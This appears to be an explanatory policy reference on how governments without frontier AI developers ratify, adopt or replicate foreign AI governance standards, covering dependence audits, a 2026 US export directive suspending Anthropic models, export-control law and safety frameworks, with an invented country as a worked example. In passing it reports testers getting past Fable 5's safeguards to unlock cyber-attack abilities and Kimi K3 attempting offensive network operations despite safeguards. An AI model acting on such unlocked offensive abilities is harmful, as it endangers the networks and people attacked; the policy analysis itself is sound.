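# How governments deal with frontier AI companies based abroad: ratifying, adopting or replicating their governance standards

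## Frontier AI developers, their home governments and the states outside

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, and other firms can build it into their own products. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind among the leading American developers and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu among the Chinese ones. A developer's home government is the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. Outside states are all the others, including the European Union. They use the models and are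 affected by them, but have no frontier developer of their own.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. CSET estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. According to figures from South Korea's science ministry, reported in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a government budgeted for today's best training run and took two years to carry it out, the leaders would by then be spending four to twelve times as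 much.

### Where a model's capabilities are set

A developer gathers training data, runs the main training computation, adjusts the model with further training (including the safety tuning that teaches it to refuse certain requests), and then sells access or publishes the model's parameters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places the difficulty for outside states in the early stages of this process. Training establishes what a model can do, every product built on the model inherits those capabilities, and no single product reveals them all. One of the paper's examples is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. A regulator in an importing country can prosecute the person who made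 an image or fine the website that carried it, but has no authority to enter the company and inspect the training.

A home government can regulate a developer's internal use of its models if it chooses to legislate. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is the closest to a model case. It requires developers above a certain size to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models, and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The internal-use duty covers models that no customer has yet bought. An outside state has little basis for imposing such a duty, because nothing has crossed its border. It can ask for similar documents as a condition of sale, as the EU AI Act does in its own way, but the penalty for refusing is losing that market, so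 a developer that can do without it can refuse.

### Middle powers and the boundary cases

Most writing on the subject calls the larger outside states "middle powers", a term with no settled meaning. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a state that has no frontier developer and so cannot regulate how models are made, but has some influence over how companies deploy them and what developers must demonstrate. That influence comes from the size of its market, its regional standing or the rules it writes.

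A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at the level of 10^26 operations, according to published third-party estimates. The threshold comes from SB 53, which counts arithmetic operations in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations.

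France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the frontier threshold. The United Kingdom is borderline for a different reason. Google DeepMind is a frontier developer with its main offices in London, but Google bought it in 2014 and is subject to American law. Schwab and colleagues include the UK among their twenty jurisdictions, which makes sense only if a developer's ownership matters more than its location.

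This sorting rule is fairly rough. It relies on outsiders' estimates of figures that companies often don't disclose, and it sets a fixed threshold even though those figures keep growing (SB 53 itself requires a yearly review of its definitions). If Mistral trained a large enough model next spring, France would leave the category that day, even though its laws hadn't changed and Mistral still bought its chips from Nvidia.

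Sources differ on which countries count as middle powers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, includes countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* reserves the term for advanced economies. Schwab and colleagues drop that limit because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, where legislators are drafting some of the most demanding rules anywhere. The EU is the hardest to place. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks it beside the United States and China because its member states lead in every layer of the technology except computing hardware, while CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) treats it as a category of its own. For a government deciding how to handle a company it cannot license, wealth and rank matter less than whether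 the company is based at home or abroad. In that respect the EU is in the same position as Kenya, though its market is much bigger.

### The powers an outside state still has

Six powers remain, and they differ a good deal in what they can reach.

- Market access. A state can ban the sale of a model on its territory or attach conditions to it. Brookings credits access to the European market with having changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. The power is worth roughly what the market is worth, which is bad news for small countries.
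- Procurement. A government is also a customer, and it can refuse to buy. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI specifies what evidence a supplier must produce, wherever the supplier built its model.
- Law on local deployment. A state keeps its full authority over the hospital, bank or platform that uses a foreign model. Schwab and colleagues cite a guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates which is advisory on paper, although a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Such rules decide who may use a model and for what, and leave the model itself as it was.
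- Investment review. A government can block the foreign purchase of a domestic firm. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which went for a little over $500 million, a major strategic loss. The power has to come before the sale, and it does nothing about developers that were foreign from the start.
- Supply of components. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and firms in Japan and South Korea hold strong positions in memory and materials.
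- Testing. A state can examine a model itself and publish what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release.

The power to withhold components looks the strongest and may be the hardest to use. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers most need to avoid. American export rules also reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington may also have some control over the shipments an outside state hoped to withhold.

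Testing has a different weakness, which is that a closed model stays on the developer's servers and testers see only as much as the developer allows. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Test results also don't oblige anyone to act. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings.

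### The standards on offer

A government that does not want to write its own rules from nothing can start from a standard that already exists. The choices fall into five kinds:

- A company safety framework is a developer's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- A home-government accord or law is a set of commitments that the developer's own government has negotiated or imposed, such as SB 53.
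- Another jurisdiction's law is a statute from a third place that has already dealt with the same companies, the EU AI Act being the usual candidate.
- A treaty binds the states that ratify it and leaves them to bring companies into line; the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is the main example.
- A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards body, of how to run a test or manage a risk, and it binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it.

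California's SB 53 requires any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how the company incorporates national and international standards. This makes a document that a company once issued voluntarily enforceable in California. An outside state that relies on the same document benefits from this only as long as California keeps enforcing it, and the company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

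### Ratifying, adopting and replicating

Ratifying means formally endorsing or relying on a foreign standard without any domestic means of enforcing it. The word is broader here than in treaty law, where ratification makes a treaty binding on a state. Adopting means writing a foreign standard into domestic law, regulation or procurement so that a domestic body can apply it. Replicating means building a domestic counterpart to something abroad, such as an evaluation body, a model or a computing cluster.

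South Korea offers examples of ratifying, adopting and replicating. It ratified when it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models. It adopted, at least in part, when a January 2026 decree made 10^26 training operations one of the conditions for special duties under its AI law. EU and Californian law already had compute thresholds of this kind, and Korea added two further tests. It is replicating by paying domestic consortia to build Korean foundation models. Governments can combine these approaches, and one with several ministries will probably end up using all three, even if nobody planned it.

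Ratifying and adopting can be hard to tell apart. A workable test is whether a domestic official can reject a product for failing the standard. A state has ratified a developer's safety framework when a minister welcomes it in a speech, and has adopted it once the purchasing office rejects bids from companies that do not follow it.

These are working definitions for this reference, and the literature has no agreed list. Chatham House offers four paths: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge across several suppliers. CERRE distinguishes direct state control over AI from indirect influence over how concentrated private power becomes. CSET sorts national efforts by motive and technical layer, and uses the term "partial sovereignty". Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several measures, including negotiated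 guarantees of access, domestic control over the computers that run the models, and open-weight models as a fallback.

Most of these schemes are about whom a state should depend on, and for what. Ratifying, adopting and replicating describe what a state does with a standard or institution that someone else has already built, so a state's choice of whom to depend on doesn't determine which of these it does. A country that aligns itself with Washington might endorse an American accord or copy SB 53 into its own law. It might also do neither and offer something else, as the United Arab Emirates did with capital and energy.

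### Influence and national security

Governments want influence over how developers test their models, what safeguards they add and when they release them. They also want to protect national security, which here means keeping access to the models and guarding against people who misuse them, whoever the developer is. Hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to rely on these models, and the worry about losing access became concrete in June 2026, when an American export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its users.

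These aims can work against each other, though policy papers often treat them as one. A state that sets strict conditions on sale may gain some influence, but the developer may then release its next model there late or not at all. Close alignment with a superpower may secure a state's supply, but Chatham House warns that the state may then have to accept that power's standards and values, even where they conflict with its own preferences.

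Protection from misuse depends partly on influence over developers, who build the safeguards, and partly on defence at home. In the joint British and American assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, and it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's parameters. Import rules in the victim's country cannot stop an attacker from running such a model on hardware abroad, so the country has to rely on its own defences. Much of that work is routine because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

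How much influence an outside state can have over frontier AI developers is disputed. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that middle powers cannot realistically expect to substantially shape frontier development in the United States and China, and should focus instead on resilience to misuse and coping with economic disruption. On access, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends combining domestic models below the frontier with varied import deals for the best foreign ones. The argument against expecting influence seems strong for a single mid-sized country, but it is weaker for the EU if Brookings is right about what the EU's market has achieved in the past. Either way, measures should be judged separately on influence and on access, since one that does not change a developer's conduct may still be worth adopting as insurance against a cut-off.

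### Estmark, an invented country

The worked examples in later sections use an invented country, Estmark, which has 20 million people and no frontier developer. Its government spends $500 million a year on AI, or $25 per inhabitant. The largest foreign developer earns $200 million a year there. One Estmark firm makes a component needed to make chips.

The sums are respectable for a country of Estmark's size but tiny compared with the industry's. At $700 billion a year, the five American companies in the Brookings figure spend the equivalent of Estmark's annual AI budget in a little over six hours. If Estmark excluded the developer, the developer would lose roughly $200 million a year in local revenue at most. Its net loss would be smaller because it would save the cost of serving the market, but its losses could grow if other countries followed Estmark's example. Anthropic raised $65 billion,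 or 325 times that revenue, in a single funding round in May 2026.

The component firm could matter more than either figure suggests. How much more depends on how long a competitor would need to make the same part and whether the part contains enough American technology for Washington to control its export too.

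## Finding out what a foreign government or company can switch off

An outside state's first task is to find out what it depends on. Until a government knows which services would stop if a foreign supplier withdrew a model, it cannot judge how much hold that supplier, or the supplier's home government, has over it. An audit of dependence takes four steps:

1. List the uses of foreign AI in government and essential services, including ordinary products that call a frontier model in the background.
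2. For each use, name the supplier of the chips, the cloud service and the model, and the government with legal authority over each supplier.
3. Estimate how long it would take to switch to something else.
4. Check whether the contract gives the customer any remedy if the supplier's own government orders the service to stop.

The first step can be hard because a ministry may know that it bought a help-desk system without knowing which model the system uses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to corporate clients, recommends checking model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour, since some software adopts a supplier's newest model automatically. The note also helps with the third step. Switching the software to another model may take only an afternoon, but the replacement may need fresh validation,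 and data-handling or sector rules may not allow it.

### The June 2026 directive

The clearest case of a home government cutting off a frontier model lasted from 12 June to 1 July 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which the company describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and went on general sale.

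At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

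Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved organisations were all American. The requirement still applied to Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access after the formal controls ended.

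The US government treated OpenAI similarly but less severely. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to only "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials the models beforehand and told them who the partners were. It called the limit a short-term step, and had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary path for sharing models with the government before release, but the June letter made this less voluntary in practice. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

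The outage is better evidence of Washington's power to cut off access than of the harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses that had already built the new models into their production work and had to stop mid-task. Losing a model that a health service had relied on for two years would have been much worse.

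The episode also showed that a ministry gains little protection by spreading its contracts across cloud companies, because those companies may all supply models from the same developer. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

### How an export licence came to cover the use of a model

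Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, can use such a letter to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Kessler testified that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. So if an allied embassy had complained to the State Department, it would have reached officials with no formal say in the decision.

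American export law has long covered more than physical shipments. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the foreign national's home country (a "deemed export"). This rule fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights (its trained parameters) fairly well, but it fits a customer in Estmark who only sends the model questions and reads its answers poorly, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

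Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS itself advised that remote access without a transfer of technology or source code is not an export. The June letter still treated remote access as a controlled release. Commerce could defend this by pointing to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this would work. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, access to a chat window should not count as a release just because it makes distillation possible.

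The legal grounds were also an odd fit. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and another over items that might reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

None of this helped foreign customers much. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. An auditor in an outside state should probably ask how long a court would take to stop an order like this, rather than whether the order is lawful.

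### Disputed accounts of the motive

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later gave the government's version. He said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had broken through Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. He also said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a broader failure, in which Amazon and five other testers found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

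Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the letter, gives a much milder account. As the company understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same ones. In the single case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model the company tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, and it had a strong interest in that result. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

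Politics may also explain the export controls. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court over it. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, which would be hard to explain if the motive were purely technical. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this reading a little, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* gives another reason, a suspicion that groups in China could access the models and use them against American infrastructure. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading.

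The public evidence does not establish whether a specific flaw or the quarrel caused the outage. Better safeguards would reduce the risk of another outage if the cause was a flaw, but not if it was the quarrel. Since the quarrel may have been the cause, I think an auditor should also record how well each supplier gets on with its own government.

### Controls on weights and chips

The US government had first tried a more orderly system. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to American technology, countries under an arms embargo had almost none, and all other countries faced caps on imported computing power. Estmark would probably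 have been in the middle tier, along with some US allies that were annoyed to be placed there.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, and BIS did not enforce it. The formal rescission came only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For the eighteen months in between, an auditor would have reached a different answer from the announcement than from the regulations. The framework was also narrower than the June letter in one respect, because a control on weights does not cover a customer who only sends questions to a model on someone else's server.

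The November rule that ended the framework tightened control over chips. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this can apply to chips already installed abroad. A data centre in Estmark that bought American chips last year will need Washington's permission if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company next year. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets BIS add more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying recipients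 with American headquarters, so in those five countries a local cloud company may need a licence where its American competitor does not.

Buying the hardware outright gives a state less control than it might expect. The chips keep running, but American law can still restrict whom their owner serves.

### Chokepoints, and the comparison with GPS

The standard theory of this kind of power comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud services that carry them,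 and describe the June directive as closing a chokepoint.

The theory also predicts that affected states will try to reduce their dependence, and some reactions fit. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The European Union had lost its newly negotiated access to Mythos within days of getting it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged the new doubts about American reliability to be justified, although it thought the government had overstated the cyber risk. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects that some countries may turn to Chinese models instead. They would then depend on Beijing, which can also restrict exports. So far governments have mostly just talked about independence, which would require expensive data centres.

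Several writers doubt that such chokepoints last. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control. American controls on encryption software collapsed in the 1990s largely because anyone could copy the code, but customers of a closed AI model never hold a copy of it. Even if these writers are right about the next five years, a hospital whose system stops working needs a substitute within days.

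Satellite navigation is the most natural comparison. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski find the parallel with AI close. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington because no assurance from an ally was ever fully credible. They think the credibility problem is worse for AI because private companies also answer to shareholders and creditors.

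The history of GPS suggests that allies will want their own frontier models, but I think it is a poor guide to whether building them would work. Ships can still find their position with ten-year-old navigation satellites, so Galileo gave Europe a lasting substitute for GPS. A domestic copy of today's best model would fall behind within months unless the state kept matching the leaders' growing budgets, and the GPS case gives little reason to think allies could do that. Navigation systems are also easy to combine, since one receiver can use several at once, whereas a new model needs testing before a bank or an army can trust it. And a GPS receiver sends nothing back to the system's operator, while the operator of an AI model receives every question the user asks.

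### Whether foreign revenue protects the customer

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep their foreign customers. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and each withdrawal loses them sales and encourages buyers to look elsewhere. But these reasons do not rule out withdrawals that a developer opposes. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 unwillingly, objected in public and worked to restore it.

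In June, however, the Commerce Department made the decision, and it does not lose the revenue. Foreign sales did not prevent the order, but they may have shortened it, since Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because before the controls ended Anthropic also gave the government a new filter and made promises about early access and testing.

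Revenue from Estmark itself would have mattered little, since losing the entire market for 18 days would cost the largest foreign developer just under $10 million.

The better protection for foreign users may have been that American customers lost access too. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order also cut off American voters and companies, who could complain to their own government. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could spare American users, and I expect such an order would last longer. The restoration in June supports this view, since American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

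### Foreign access to data

A supplier's home government may also be able to read a customer's data, which is the other half of Farrell and Newman's theory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about the Act, even among US allies. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that a foreign legal claim over data stored in Canada would put the country's data sovereignty at risk. China requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

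The audit should therefore record where each supplier has its headquarters as well as where its servers are. A data centre in Estmark's capital keeps the data in the country, but if an American company runs it, American authorities can still demand the data. The customer may not notice such access as it would an outage, so the audit should not rely on past incidents to reveal it.

### Estmark's audit

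Suppose Estmark's auditors find two important uses of a foreign model. The first is a cyber-defence tool that would take 40 days to replace and whose absence costs $200,000 a day. The second is an office assistant that would take three days to replace but costs $500,000 a day while it is missing, because so many civil servants use it. A simple estimate of the loss from an outage is:

loss = daily cost × the shorter of the outage and the switching time

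If an outage lasted 18 days, as the June controls did, the cyber-defence tool would be unavailable throughout, and its loss would cost $3.6 million. The office assistant would be unavailable for only three days, until its replacement was running, and its loss would cost $1.5 million. The total of $5.1 million is about 1 percent of what Estmark's government spends on AI each year.

| Length of outage | Loss from cyber-defence tool | Loss from office assistant |
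|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 18 days | $3.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 60 days | $8.0 million | $1.5 million |

The office assistant causes the larger loss at first, but its loss stops growing after day three, and the tool's loss overtakes it during the eighth day. The formula also shows when preparation is worth paying for. In an 18-day outage, cutting the tool's switching time from 40 days to 10 would save $1.6 million, but cutting it to 20 would save nothing, because the original would return before the replacement was ready.

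These figures are hard to rely on because the formula assumes that Estmark switches at once, and nobody knows on the first day whether an outage will last two weeks or two years. If officials wait a week in the hope that Washington will relent, losing the office assistant costs another $3.5 million. If they switch immediately, they pay for new licences, testing and training, which the formula leaves out, and may then have to decide whether to switch back.

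A constant daily cost also describes cyber defence poorly. Little may happen on most days without the tool, but a single intrusion that it would have caught could cost more than the rest of the outage combined. The formula can also overstate the cost if an older model from the same developer still works, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in June, because the true daily cost is then only the difference in value between the two models.

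The switching times are probably too short, because the auditors estimated each one separately. In an outage, both systems would fail on the same day, and their owners would compete with each other and with every other affected country for the same engineers and alternative suppliers. The alternative may also be unavailable. An official who gave up on Fable 5 on 26 June and turned to OpenAI's newest models would have found that the American government had asked for limits on those too. A switching time should count only if the replacement is subject to a different government or runs on hardware that Estmark controls, and the most capable models may have no such replacement. Open-weight models are the usual fallback, though they are somewhat less capable.

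The contract is unlikely to protect Estmark if it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski found that customers in allied countries lost access in June without any contractual remedy, and that ordinary continuity plans did not cover a legally required withdrawal that the supplier could not reverse. Estmark could try to negotiate better terms, but compensation would arrive long after the outage, and a contract with a developer does not bind the developer's government.

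The formula also puts the cost of a threat at zero, since nothing has stopped working. But a government that believes its cyber defences could be cut off suddenly may concede something else to keep them running, such as a trade rule or a contract with a Chinese supplier. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for its own technology partnership. A concession like that could cost Estmark far more than $5.1 million, even without an outage.

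## Ratifying standards written by developers or their home governments

Once a government knows what a foreign supplier could switch off, its easiest response is to endorse a standard that someone else has written. It can sign a declaration or treaty, welcome the safety frameworks that developers publish, or accept tests by the developer's home government in place of its own. Most of these steps take a minister little time.

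Declarations require the least of the governments that sign them. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published online by Japan's foreign ministry, the signatories "express our desire to pursue an approach to AI" that favours enterprise and innovation. It would be hard to show that a government had breached this wording. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens similarly, with a list of things its signatories affirm and recognise.

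Four other texts ask for more, and they differ in who can rewrite them and who checks the work.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who checks compliance | What an outside state can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer | Mostly the developer | Complain, or stop buying |
| US order on testing, June 2026 | The White House, with agencies filling in the details | The White House and the agencies | US agencies, in private | Nothing under the order, and it may never hear of the breach |
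| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House and six companies | The signatories | Auditors whom the companies hire | Complain, or stop buying |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 57 states and the EU | The states that have joined | Those states, individually and together | If it has joined, raise the matter with another member state |

### Company safety frameworks since Seoul

Company safety frameworks date from 2023. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks. By December 2025 METR could find twelve published frameworks, so by its count at least eight of the twenty companies had not kept the promise. The governments that had welcomed the promise could not enforce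 it.

The twelve documents also vary a good deal, so a minister who welcomes "the industry's safety frameworks" is endorsing many different standards. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions for halting development. The thresholds are hard to compare even where they cover the same danger. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold at models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft uses four grades, which depend on both the user's skill and the weapon's novelty. Cohere's framework is mostly about more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

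Checking compliance is mostly up to the company. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company must hold back a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the company judges what is sufficient. All twelve companies address accountability, but METR describes this element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight.

All twelve also provide for their own revision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the eight with conditions for halting development, but in February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A government that had endorsed the policy in December would have been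 endorsing a weaker one by March without having decided to.

The change is defensible, since a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. An outside state might agree with this argument. But Anthropic did not need the state's agreement, and a state that objected could only complain or buy from another company.

### The June 2026 order on testing

A government that distrusts the companies' own checks might prefer to rely on Washington's. The main text here is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It works in three steps:

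1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order had allowed the government 90 days. The order rules out using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing and gives nobody a right to sue the government over how it carries out the process. It does not mention foreign governments.

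The agencies had until early August to work out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish the result, which left allies and the public uncertain about its contents. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

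Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some leaked terms, which cover high-security storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by officials from several parts of the administration. Another Axios report in September found no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models cause before release, and said that even the companies involved were largely working from memory.

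Outsiders learn almost nothing about the results either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the findings, or even disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". A foreign ministry hoping to rely on that review had only his one-word description of it. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gave outsiders far more information.

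Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a cyber test could help an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues that the government could still publish its criteria and its definition of a covered model. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its developer has connections to the administration. The same doubt applies when the government restricts a model, as it did with Fable 5. Critics who want less regulation also dislike the secrecy. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reports that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings may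 not volunteer for a review they know little about. Other governments therefore can't assume that every American model has been reviewed.

The order is also narrower than it may look from abroad, because its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), tests for help with biological or chemical weapons come under separate voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A foreign health ministry worried about engineered viruses would be relying on those agreements, even if its government had endorsed the order.

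### The White House Accord and its deadlines

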